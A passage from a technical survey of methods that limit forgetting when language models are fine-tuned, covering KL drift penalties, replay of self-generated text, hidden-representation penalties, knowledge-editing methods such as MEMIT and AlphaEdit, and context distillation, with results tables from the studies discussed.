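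General text has another weakness when the aim is to protect particular facts. If interference between similar entities causes most of the damage, the useful anchor points are those about entities that resemble the new ones. Van de Ven and colleagues mention a similar idea from cognitive science, that replaying old data resembling the new may be enough. A random web page seldom mentions which country a small town is in. If such a sentence about a given town appeared once in ten million tokens, a replay set of 100,000 passages of 100 tokens would contain it about once. For a new set of places, a few thousand questions about real towns would probably protect neighbouring facts better than general text, though none of these studies compared the two.

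### Text the original model writes from an empty prompt

A language model can write a substitute for its own training data. Given only the marker that begins a text, it produces passages on whatever subjects it considers likely. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, derive this choice from the KL divergence between the two models over whole texts:

KL(reference‖trained) = Σₓ p_ref(x) ln(p_ref(x) / p_θ(x))

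The sum runs over every possible text x, so no computer could evaluate it directly. But it is also an average over texts drawn from the reference model, and the logarithm splits into two parts:

KL(reference‖trained) = E[ln p_ref(x)] + E[−ln p_θ(x)]

The first part does not depend on the weights in training. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on text the reference model wrote. Minimising the KL divergence over all texts therefore amounts to adding such text to the training data:

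L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · E[−ln p_θ(x)], with x written by the reference model

This is closely related to the token-by-token penalty. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence over whole texts equals the sum of the forward KL at each position, averaged over texts from the reference model. Under this derivation, the anchor points are the reference model's own texts, weighted by how often it would write each one. These texts can be generated before training, so the reference model doesn't have to be kept in memory during training.

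The estimate is unbiased only if the sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly. At each step, Bansal and Sanghavi sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability, so their texts are somewhat more predictable than texts sampled from the model's full distribution.

They tested the method on OLMo-1B, an early model in the OLMo series that had seen little mathematics. They trained it on 400,000 mathematics questions with worked answers and then measured its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its average score on four groups of general benchmarks:

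| Training | General benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With the original model's answers to the same questions | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| With an equal number of passages from OLMo's pretraining data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With an equal number of texts from an empty prompt | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| With half as many texts from an empty prompt | 28.2 | 29.3 |
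| LoRA | 28.2 | 20.2 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 27.3 | 28.4 |

Training on the original model's answers to the training questions as well approximates a forward KL penalty on the new text by sampling, and is equivalent to λ = 1 at the first token of each answer. This recovered about a quarter of the lost general performance, but it removed a third of the gain in mathematics because the old answers were mostly wrong. Texts generated from an empty prompt rarely contain the same questions, so they don't conflict with the new answers.

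Generated text did better than real pretraining data, which surprised Bansal and Sanghavi. Nearly all the difference comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where generated text scored 23.2 and pretraining data scored 10.7. On common-sense questions the two were almost equal. Bansal and Sanghavi suggest that the pretraining data are too noisy. The type of loss may also matter, because Marek and colleagues found that real and generated text worked equally well when they matched the reference model's full probabilities on both.

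The advantage over an ℓ2 penalty is also small. The best setting for generated text beat the ℓ2 penalty by about one point on each measure, and Bansal and Sanghavi chose that setting by its results on these same tests. In Kaplan and colleagues' test on facts, however, an ℓ2 penalty did much worse than a drift penalty. Penalties on the weights may compare better when the new task is a skill that has little in common with the old ones.

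In a second experiment, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on 32,000 medical questions with worked reasoning. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its average on three medical tests from 41.6% to 48.1% but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 45.0% to 35.8%. With generated text mixed in, the model reached 52.5% on the medical tests and 51.7% on AIME. It did better at medicine partly because it still checked itself often. The original model wrote "Wait", a sign of self-checking, 4.9 times per medical answer, compared with 2.4 times after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.2 times with generated text. On a set of graduate-level science questions, however, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 43.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and was only slightly higher, at 44.4%, with generated text.

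Even some models trained to answer users can generate usable text from an empty prompt. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the starting marker, and it produced the opening of a medical paper, an account of the Cinderella story and some Python code. In the Verilog experiment, a KL penalty on text generated this way prevented forgetting as well as a penalty on OLMo's data. Riemer and colleagues had earlier tried replaying text generated by their models and found it too repetitive to help much. The results may differ because the text was generated differently.

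Like web text, generated text seldom covers rare facts, since a model is unlikely to write about an obscure town unprompted. It also includes the model's mistakes, so training on it preserves them along with the model's knowledge.

### Spare capacity and the learning rate

Marek and colleagues conclude that forgetting comes from drift on the pretraining distribution, and that learning something new does not have to cause it. To demonstrate this, they taught a 2-million-parameter model to add, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. Before each new task, they had the current model generate examples of the earlier ones. The model forgot nothing with these examples, but its accuracy on old tasks collapsed when they were left out.

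The condition is that the model has room for the new material. The nearly full model had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and no penalty weight let it improve its Spanish without getting worse at English. A model of the same size that had trained on only 20 tokens per parameter did so with a KL penalty. In related runs, a strong penalty kept small or heavily trained models from reaching the target score in Spanish even after 100 passes through the data. Among models that began with the same loss on pretraining text, larger ones forgot less.

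That last finding seems to contradict the larger losses that Riemer and colleagues saw in larger models, but the two studies compared models differently. Marek and colleagues trained every model to the same loss on the new text, while Riemer and colleagues used the same training examples and learning rate for every model. More capacity makes it possible to learn without forgetting, but a large model can still forget a lot if training changes it quickly and nothing in the loss protects its old abilities.

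Developers now train some small open models on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter, so these models may well be near their capacity for storing knowledge. Even so, a model at capacity should have to forget only a little to learn a few thousand new facts.

A low learning rate also reduces forgetting, but training then takes many more steps. With replay, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and the model still forgot little, which made training much faster. Comparing the two models on extra text adds computation to each step, but it may also reduce the number of steps.

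Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and they often measured forgetting as an increase in loss on pretraining text. Penalising output changes on similar text limits that increase almost by design. The Verilog experiment is stronger evidence because it used benchmark questions and a model with a billion parameters, though it covers only one new subject.

### Chosen prompts and the trained model's own answers

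Chat models have skills, such as following a user's instructions, that text generated from an empty prompt may rarely exercise. One solution is to collect a broad set of user prompts and compare the two models on answers to those. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, tried this when teaching a model new knowledge. The aim was an assistant that knew the company's internal documents and still behaved like a normal chatbot.

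The team started from Qwen3-8B and trained it on the documents. To protect its behaviour, they mixed in answers that Qwen3-8B had itself written to prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chat and instruction data. After this training they added a repair stage with no documents in it:

1. The trained model answers a Tulu 3 prompt.
2. The original Qwen3-8B reads the answer and gives a probability for each token in it.
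3. Training lowers the probability of tokens that the trained model found more likely than the original did, and raises it for those the trained model found less likely.

This is the sampled estimate of reverse KL used in RLHF. It is valid here because the model being trained generated the text. Training on text the model has just generated is called on-policy.

| Model | Questions about the documents | Instruction following (IFEval) |
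|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat answers | 36% | 79% |
| The same, after repair | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat answers prevented most of the loss in instruction following but reduced how much the model learned. The repair stage brought both scores to within two points of the best in the table. Thinking Machines attribute the rise in document recall from 36% to 41% to better chat skills. The model may have already known those answers and become better at giving them.

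The repair probably did not erase the new knowledge because the Tulu 3 prompts had nothing to do with the company. The original model had never read the documents, so matching its outputs on questions about the company would have moved the trained model back towards the original's guesses. A user of this method therefore has to choose repair prompts unrelated to the new facts, which is harder if those facts concern common subjects.

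No mixture of documents and chat answers kept instruction following at its original level, and even training on chat answers alone lowered it. Thinking Machines then trained Qwen3-32B on its own answers to Tulu 3 prompts, which gave it nothing new to learn. Its instruction-following score still fell at every practical learning rate they tried.

The reason is that sampled text provides only one token at each position, while a full KL penalty compares whole distributions. Suppose both models have the same distribution at some position, with a probability of 0.9 on "France". A full KL penalty has zero gradient there. With sampled text, the next token is "France" nine times out of ten on average, and the gradient on its logit is then 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Otherwise, the gradient is 0.9 − 0 = 0.9. These average to zero, but each batch contains only a few samples, so the weights still move. Thinking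 Machines suggests that once the weights have moved, the fixed answers no longer come from the current model, and the errors build up over long answers.

Their repair method avoids this by generating new answers as the model changes and comparing them with the original model, which stays fixed. Matching the original model's full probabilities on the fixed answers would also remove the sampling noise, but they did not try it. Marek and colleagues found that, on generated text, matching full probabilities caused slightly less forgetting than matching sampled tokens.

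A penalty on the model's own answers can also be applied during the new training rather than after it. *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (Fu, Katevas and colleagues, 2026) used one for generative retrieval, where a language model finds a document by generating a short code for it. Learning these codes severely damages the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A 600-million-parameter Qwen model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 32 to 6,956 within 25 training updates and ended near 54,000.

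At each training step, the model being trained continues some ordinary text prompts, and a forward KL penalty is applied to the difference between its probabilities and the original model's along those continuations. With this penalty, the final perplexity was 88, and the share of correct documents among the top ten results was nearly unchanged, at 63.5% compared with 63.9%. Across three models and two datasets, the penalty reduced KL divergence on Wikipedia text by 81% to 94%. This is a large improvement, but the divergence was very high without the penalty, and the small Qwen model still chose the same most likely next token as the original only 46% of the time.

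Fu and colleagues also tried a penalty weight that adjusts itself. The code keeps a running average of the drift, K, and compares it with a target, ε. It then updates the weight by

λ_next = λ · exp(η(K/ε − 1))

where η sets the speed of adjustment, with limits on how far λ can move. The weight rises when drift exceeds the target and falls when drift is below it. Retrieval improved in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, compared with a fixed weight of 1. A target for drift may also be easier to carry from one project to another than a value of λ, whose effect depends on how the code averages the losses. It still has to be measured on text that represents what the model should keep.

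## Penalties on hidden representations

A drift penalty can also compare the two models at their inner layers, using the distance between their hidden representations of the same text:

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · (average over tokens and chosen layers of d(h, h′))

Here h is the trained model's vector for a token at one layer, h′ is the reference model's, and d is a measure of distance. The simplest choice is mean squared error, which averages the squared differences over the n numbers in each vector:

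d(h, h′) = (1/n) Σⱼ (hⱼ − h′ⱼ)²

Mean squared error grows with changes in both direction and length, whereas cosine distance ignores length.

Another option is to measure distance in the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites a hidden vector as a much longer list of numbers, called features. It is trained to reconstruct the original vector using only a few nonzero features for each token. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by letting the concepts overlap. If each feature matches roughly one concept, a penalty on features could protect old concepts while leaving room for new ones.

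### What each kind of penalty leaves free

An output penalty lets the inner layers change in any way that preserves the next-token probabilities on the chosen text. A penalty on an inner layer also protects information that has no effect on the next token there but may matter in other texts. However, it doesn't constrain the output directly. For example, a penalty at layer 14 produces no gradient for the weights of later layers, so those layers can still change the output. Penalising an inner layer also discourages changes to its representations that make no difference to the output.

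Suppose that a hidden vector has only two numbers, (10, 0.1), and that the later layers set France's lead over Italy, in logits, to 20 times the second number. France leads by 2, which gives it a probability of 0.88 if these are the only two answers. Here are three ways the model might change:

| Change | Mean squared error | Cosine distance | KL divergence of outputs | Probability of France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
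| The vector rotates by 90° to (−0.1, 10), and the later layers adjust to match | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The first number halves, giving (5, 0.1) | 12.5 | 0.00005 | 0 | 0.88 |
| The second number changes sign, giving (10, −0.1) | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1.52 | 0.12 |

After the rotation, the later layers can recover the old lead by multiplying the first number by −20. The change with by far the smallest mean squared error is the only one that flips the answer, because it lies along the one direction to which the later layers respond.

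Hidden vectors take up much less space than output distributions. At two bytes per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 kilobytes, while a distribution over 150,000 tokens takes 300 kilobytes. So it is practical to record the reference model's vectors before training, at least for one layer.

A penalty on hidden representations conflicts with learning when it is applied to the new training text, much as an output penalty does. Before a model can learn to answer that Bergadena is in Greece, some of its hidden vectors for the question of where Bergadena is have to change, and the penalty penalises those changes at every layer it covers.

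### Feature distillation in vision

The idea comes from research on images. *FitNets* (2015) extended distillation from outputs to hidden representations by training a small network to match a larger one's features. A year later, *Less-forgetting Learning in Deep Neural Networks* used last-layer features to limit forgetting.

Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, compared features from several depths at once. Their penalty, LDIFS, is the squared distance between the original and trained networks' features on the new training images. They fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions, on ten image datasets separately. To measure forgetting, they trained a new linear classifier on the network's frozen features for each of several other datasets and compared its accuracy before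 and after fine-tuning. Averaged over the ten runs, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy on the new dataset | Change on other datasets (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.6% | −2.6 |
| ℓ2 penalty on the weights | 90.7% | +0.3 |
| LDIFS | 91.7% | +0.9 |

LDIFS prevented slightly more forgetting than the ℓ2 penalty and did not reduce learning. In a test on satellite images, matching features from only the last layer worked less well than matching features from several layers.

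Mukhoti and colleagues also trained CLIP on sequences of three datasets and compared LDIFS with Li and Hoiem's output penalty. Accuracy on datasets outside the sequence fell by about 4 points with the output penalty and changed by at most 0.23 points with LDIFS. The comparison favours LDIFS because they measured accuracy with a newly trained classifier. This tests whether information survives in the features, which LDIFS protects directly, but not whether the network still gives its old answers. Researchers have since tried LDIFS as a defence against misalignment in language models.

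### Sparse features for a sequence of tasks

*SAE-FD* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to limit forgetting in language models that learn one task after another. Their main benchmark, TRACE, has eight tasks, including stance detection, code completion and simplifying German text. The autoencoder turns the 4,096 numbers that the last feed-forward layer produces for each token into 32,768 features.

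After each task, the method runs the model on 200 examples from that task and stores the resulting feature vectors. While the model learns later tasks, the penalty compares its current feature vectors on some of these examples with the stored vectors. The method therefore needs old training examples, and the reference for each task is the model as it was when that task ended.

The penalty is the cosine distance between the full feature vectors plus the mean squared error over the features that were active in the stored version. The cosine term includes the inactive features, so it discourages large changes in them, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as entirely unconstrained.

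With Llama-2-7B-Chat, they report these results:

| Method | Average score after all eight tasks | Average change on earlier tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA alone | 34.3 | −18.5 |
| Li and Hoiem's output penalty | 41.9 | −6.5 |
| EWC | 42.4 | −6.0 |
| GORP, which projects gradients into low-rank subspaces | 50.4 | −0.7 |
| Sparse-feature penalty | 52.7 | −0.5 |

Many of the competing scores come from earlier papers with different training schedules, so the table is only a rough comparison. The paper's own comparison is more informative. Using sparse features instead of plain mean squared error reduced forgetting from 3.3 points to 1.5 on Mistral-7B and from 0.96 to 0.69 on Vicuna-7B.

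Much of the benefit seems to come from the way the method sets the penalty weight. On Llama-2, a fixed weight of 1 led to 2.4 points of forgetting, compared with 0.5 for a weight that the code adjusts towards

λ = ρ/(1 − ρ) · L_task / L_penalty

With ρ at 0.15, this rule keeps the penalty near 15% of the total loss. Fu and colleagues' rule raises λ when drift grows, but this one lowers it, because a larger drift needs a smaller λ to make up the same share. λ is highest at the start of a task, when the task loss is high.

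Small differences in these results mean little. As ρ rose from 0.10 to 0.35, the change on earlier tasks went from +0.06 to −0.46, −0.51 and then +0.63, with no clear trend. The 0.2-point advantage over GORP is much smaller than this variation.

### Anchoring every layer

Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, used demonstrations to train a model with image and text inputs to control a robot. At all 24 layers, a mean squared error penalty compared the model's vectors for the camera images and instructions with those of a frozen copy given the same inputs. The penalty excluded the extra positions from which the model predicts the robot's movements, so the new behaviour had positions of its own, which a new fact in a language model does not have.

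The team tested the robot in simulated scenes that differed from the training scenes. LIBERO-PRO rewords instructions and swaps objects or their positions, while LIBERO-Plus varies things like lighting, camera angle and sensor noise. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Training | LIBERO-PRO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Image-and-text model frozen | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.0 | 85.1 |
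| Weight decay on the LoRA weights | 62.4 | 85.6 |
| Hidden penalty | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Hidden penalty and direction-word loss | 71.9 | 90.3 |

The direction-word loss trains the model to name the direction the robot should move. The hidden penalty beat five alternatives that limited how far the weights could change, including a lower LoRA rank and a lower learning rate. Weight decay was the best of the five. Freezing the model prevents all drift but did much worse than ordinary fine-tuning, so the model needed to change.

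Dalal and colleagues also measured how much of its earlier abilities the model kept. Under ordinary fine-tuning, it lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images within 10,000 steps. With both added losses, it kept about 65% of that accuracy. They don't report this figure for the hidden penalty alone.

The model lost this third of its accuracy even though its representations had changed little by another measure, centred kernel alignment. This measure compares the geometry of two sets of vectors, ignoring rotation and overall scale, and equals 1 when they match. For text tokens, similarity to the original model was 0.91 with both added losses, compared with 0.34 at the last layer after ordinary fine-tuning. The score does not cover image tokens, which may have changed more. The penalty also used only robot scenes, which may be poor anchor points for questions about other images.

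The full method made training 28% slower and used 0.7 gigabytes of extra memory. The frozen copy needs no output layer because the penalty uses only hidden vectors.

### Editing facts with a closed-form solution

Neither of these studies taught a model new facts, but knowledge editing does. Some editing methods directly calculate the best trade-off between adding new facts and preserving old representations, instead of reaching it through gradual training.

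MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treats the output matrix W of a feed-forward layer as an associative memory that maps each subject's key k to an output vector m. To add new facts, MEMIT looks for the matrix that minimises

Σ_old ‖Wk − m‖² + Σ_new ‖Wk − m‖²

For old subjects, m is what the layer already produces, so the first sum is a squared-error penalty on changes to the layer's outputs. The second sum plays the part of the task loss. Both are quadratic in W, so setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

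ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys, and R contains the differences between the desired outputs and the current ones. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over old keys, which the method estimates from a sample of text. Multiplying by the inverse makes the update small in directions where old keys tend to have large components.

To find the desired outputs, MEMIT first uses gradient descent to search for a hidden vector that makes the model give the new answer. It then spreads the required change over several layers, six in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters.

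Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to add 10,000 real facts to GPT-J at once. The model then answered correctly for 96.7% of them, and for 89.7% when they reworded the question. Fine-tuning with weight decay reached 69.6% and 64.8%. With MEMIT, accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. The small drop is weaker evidence of retention than it appears, because the model answered few of those questions correctly before the edit, and newly correct answers could have offset lost ones.

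AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaces MEMIT's compromise with a constraint. It collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and finds the directions that those keys hardly use, called their null space. It then restricts the update to these directions with a projection matrix P. For any preserved key k₀, Pk₀ is zero, so

(W + ΔP)k₀ = Wk₀

and the layer's output stays the same.

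Suppose all the old keys point along (1, 0) and the new key is (1, 1). Let r be the change in output that the new fact needs. An update of r times (0.5, 0.5) produces the full change for the new key, but it also produces half of that change for an old key of (1, 0). An update of r times (0, 1) produces the full change for the new key without changing the output for any old key.

The constraint becomes fragile when the new key resembles the old ones. If the new key is (1, 0.1), the update has to be r times (0, 10). An old key that the sample missed, such as (1, 0.05), would receive half the change. In practice, AlphaEdit's null space is approximate. Fang and colleagues keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below 0.01, not only those at zero, and *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the finite sample of keys makes the projection inexact.

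AlphaEdit's guarantee covers the sampled keys, but does not stop edits from interfering with close neighbours outside the sample, such as facts about similar subjects. Fang and colleagues made 2,000 deliberately false edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100. The model preferred the new answer in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. But its score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT.

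### How many edits a model can take

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced AlphaEdit's main scores for edits and related facts, then extended the test to 10,000 edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and deteriorated after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also damaged general abilities and the refusal of unsafe requests. AlphaEdit's advantage was uneven on newer models.

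Other studies also found that AlphaEdit usually withstands more edits than MEMIT but has a limit. In *MetaKE* (2026), MEMIT's scores on several general language tasks fell to near zero late in a run of 3,000 edits to Llama 3, while AlphaEdit's were much more stable. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) found that AlphaEdit withstood more edits than the other methods tested, but models edited with it eventually lost general abilities too.

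The limit can also come much earlier. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026), AlphaEdit reduced a Qwen model to 27.5% on MMLU after 1,000 edits, close to the score of about 25% expected from guessing. MEMIT left the same model at 60.5% but reduced a Mistral model to 24.3%. Every edit still counted as successful, and results on the usual test of related facts looked normal. Anyone editing a model should therefore test its general abilities along the way, because it can lose them and still recall the edits.

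Kaplan and colleagues taught 8,000 facts in their controlled test, more than AlphaEdit handled reliably in sequence. MEMIT added more than 8,000 in a single batch, but on a different model and with a different retention test. These results don't show whether editing or training with a drift penalty is better for a large set of new facts.

### Does representation drift predict forgetting?

In some experiments, models whose hidden representations drifted more also forgot more. Kaplan and colleagues found that the representations of held-out entities moved by 11% with ordinary SFT and by 5% with their output penalty, which also preserved more facts. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the fine-tuning methods that moved CLIP's features furthest generally produced the most forgetting.

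*DLLM-JEPA* (Nam, 2026) found that changing the training loss can break this pattern. It used masked diffusion models, which fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. An added loss trained the model to predict the average hidden vector of a heavily masked text from a lightly masked version of the same text. The target vector came from a slowly updated copy of the model being trained, so this loss did not hold the model near its starting point.

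For LLaDA-8B on GSM8K, the added loss increased representation drift to 1.36 times that of ordinary fine-tuning in one configuration and 3.60 times in a gentler one. Drift was measured as cosine distance on Wikipedia text. Yet across three tasks, forgetting was 43% to 58% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, measured as the rise in loss on such text.

The 3.60 figure is less striking than it seems, because it comes from a single run per method and neither model forgot anything by this measure. The loss on Wikipedia text fell very slightly in both. Across ten runs of each method, drift's correlation with forgetting was 0.94 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.75 with the added loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. Drift can therefore help to rank runs that use the same method, but using it to compare different methods is risky.

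*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* gives another reason for caution, because a model can stop using knowledge long before it loses the representations behind it. In the artificial-grammar experiment, the number of steps before the old behaviour disappeared was proportional to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while the number before the representations deteriorated was proportional to 1/η². Cutting the learning rate to a tenth would therefore make the old behaviour last 10 times as many steps and the representations 100 times as many.

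The explanation is that the training data push the model's behaviour steadily in one direction, so those updates add up, whereas the representations deteriorate through random differences between batches, which partly cancel. To test this, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped suppressing tokens once they were unlikely enough, and the representations deteriorated at the same rate as before.

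The pattern also appeared in ordinary language. A small model pretrained on English and French, then trained only on English, largely stopped writing French well before 100 steps. Its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100 steps, and until then it recovered its French as soon as French text returned to the training data. The evidence from larger models is weaker, since two Qwen coding models showed the same pattern only in some cases.

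In the grammar experiment, this study's main test compares the vectors that one model gives to two equivalent inputs, one of which uses a deleted rule, rather than comparing the model's vectors with those of the original model. If both vectors moved together, the test would show no loss, even though they had drifted from the original model's. A penalty on hidden representations might therefore penalise changes that leave the old knowledge intact.

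The researchers tried an ℓ2 penalty that pulled the weights towards their pretrained values, but they did not try a penalty on hidden representations. The ℓ2 penalty delayed or prevented the loss of representations without changing how quickly the old behaviour disappeared. A hidden penalty could have the same weakness, preserving knowledge that the model no longer uses in its answers. That is a reason to penalise output drift as well when the aim is to keep the answers.

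## Reference models that have read the new fact

An ordinary reference model does not know the new fact, so at the answer token a drift penalty pulls the trained model back towards its old guess. One way round this is to put the fact in the reference model's prompt. The model in training sees only the question, and learns to give the same probabilities as the copy that can read the fact. This is self-distillation with a context-conditioned reference, also known as context distillation. If c is the text containing the fact and x is the question, the loss is

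L(θ) = average over answer tokens of KL(p_ref(· | c, x) ‖ p_θ(· | x))

Suppose the reference model, with "Bergadena is in Greece" in its prompt, gives Greece a probability of 0.97, Italy 0.02 and Spain 0.01. The trained model's optimum is to match those probabilities, whereas with a forward KL penalty at λ = 1 its optimum would give Greece 0.55. The loss has no opposing second term, so there is no λ to choose.

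The model learns by closing the gap between the two copies, so this loss, unlike a drift penalty, starts high (2.10 in the example) and falls during training. It does not directly limit drift from the original model, and discourages drift only where the added text makes no difference to the prediction. For example, if both copies give "town" a probability of 0.5 and "city" 0.3 after "Bergadena is a", the gradient there is zero, whereas ordinary SFT on an answer containing "town" would push that word's probability towards 1.

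At the answer token, though, the logit of Greece relative to Italy rises by 5.7, nearly as much as under SFT (6.8) and much more than under the penalty in the earlier example (2.4). If similar places interfere with each other in the way Kaplan and colleagues propose, a context-conditioned reference should protect a model's skills and style better than its knowledge of Milan. It is unclear whether this is true, because researchers have mostly tested these methods on general benchmarks and not on held-out known facts of the same kind as the new ones.

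### Questions written from documents

Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, call their version prompt distillation. It needs only the documents:

1. The model reads a document and writes varied questions about it.
2. With the document still in its prompt, it answers them.
3. A frozen copy reads the document, question and answer, and gives its probabilities at every token of the answer. The model in training reads only the question and answer.
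4. Training minimises the forward KL divergence between the two, at a temperature of 2.

The model samples its answers at a high temperature, which makes them varied but sometimes wrong. This does little harm because the answers are used only as input. After a mistake in an answer, the reference's next-token probabilities can still favour a return to the facts. SFT uses the sampled tokens as targets, and its accuracy fell when the answers were sampled at the same high temperature.

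The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 200 documents from each of four sources: Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They measured forgetting on six subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The first column of results averages the four sources:

| Method | Questions about the documents | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with retrieval | 89.2% | 38.3% |
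| Ordinary SFT | 80.7% | 31.9% |
| Prompt distillation | 88.4% | 34.0% |
| Prompt distillation with an extra KL term | 87.8% | 37.2% |
| The same with more questions | 90.5% | 37.9% |

The model learned much more from prompt distillation than from SFT, but distillation by itself prevented only a third of the loss on MMLU-Pro. Adding an ordinary forward KL penalty prevented most of the rest and reduced learning by only 0.6 points. The penalty was applied to the half of each batch that came from Tulu 3, whose instructions were unrelated to the documents.

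The version in the last row used 200 training questions per test question instead of 30, a model specialised in writing questions, and a single pass through the data. It answered slightly more questions than the original model did with retrieval, and lost less than half a point on MMLU-Pro.

Kujanpää and colleagues also tried reverse KL as the main loss. The model learned less than with forward KL in every matched comparison, by 2 points on average at a temperature of 2 and by 5.5 points at a temperature of 1. Forward KL heavily penalises a model for giving little probability to a token the reference favours, which is the usual situation with a new fact. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers and served as the reference, a 14-billion-parameter model learned less from each of the four sources than it did from its own copy. The team suggest that training then goes partly into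 copying the larger model's style.

Deep Context Distillation matches hidden representations as well as outputs, moving those of the trained model towards the ones the model computes with the document in its context. Kujanpää and colleagues briefly tried matching inner layers too, but found that matching outputs alone was simpler and efficient enough.

### Splitting a document in two

Prompt distillation has to generate questions and answers before training can start. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) avoids this step with a method called DiSC, which picks five sentences from each document. For each one, the frozen reference reads all the preceding text and then the sentence, while the model in training reads the sentence alone. The loss is the forward KL divergence over the sentence's tokens. The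 code blocks attention between the five sentences so that it can process them all in one pass.

Suppose an article begins "A flood hit Bergadena, in Greece, on Tuesday" and continues "The mayor of Bergadena asked Athens for help." After "asked", the copy that has read the first sentence gives "Athens" a higher probability than the copy that has not. Matching that probability teaches the model something about where Bergadena is. The method can teach a fact only if knowing it helps to predict a later sentence, so it may miss facts that a document mentions once and never returns to.

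The team trained four models on 5,000 invented news stories about changes in the world, and separately on 3,226 biomedical documents. These are the news results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | News questions | Instruction following | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning, best learning rate for the news | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
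| Fine-tuning, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 36.3 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC, learning rate chosen to limit forgetting | 44.2 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

The KL penalty, which used a plain reference and a weight of 0.1, recovered little in this test. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it left instruction following slightly worse than fine-tuning alone did. But Padmanabhan and colleagues ran it only at the learning rate at which ordinary fine-tuning taught the model the most, so the test doesn't compare it fairly with DiSC.

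The last two rows are a better comparison. For each method, the team tried ten learning rates and kept the run that learned the most while losing no more than about five points on any of the three skills. Ordinary fine-tuning then retained about as much as DiSC, but DiSC scored higher on the new material in all eight combinations of model and subject, by an average of 6.9 points on the news and 4.4 on biomedicine. The biomedical test has only 209 questions, so two of its four gains amount to two or three questions each.

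Padmanabhan and colleagues also found that fine-tuning did the most damage to instruction following, mathematics and code, the abilities that the models' developers had improved most after pretraining. Across the seven benchmarks, the gain from that later training correlated with the loss from fine-tuning at 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth. Qwen3-8B had got worse at two benchmarks during its later training, and fine-tuning on the news improved its score on one of them. These results suggest that training on raw documents partly returns a chat model to its pretrained behaviour. A reference model copied from the chat model counteracts that reversal, whether or not it has read the document.

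### Training on the model's own answers

Both of these methods use fixed text. SDFT, from Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, is on-policy, a choice motivated partly by *RL's Razor*, an earlier paper that linked on-policy training to less forgetting. One step works like this:

1. The model answers a question with no help.
2. A reference copy sees the question along with a worked answer, and the source document if there is one. It gives its probabilities at every token of the answer the model has just written.
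3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the reference's.
4. The reference's weights move a small way towards the model's.

Suppose the model writes "Bergadena is in Italy". After "Bergadena is in", the reference gives Greece a probability of 0.97. The loss compares the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the model can learn the right answer at that position even though it wrote the wrong one. An estimate based only on the sampled token would lower the probability of Italy but wouldn't specifically raise that of Greece.

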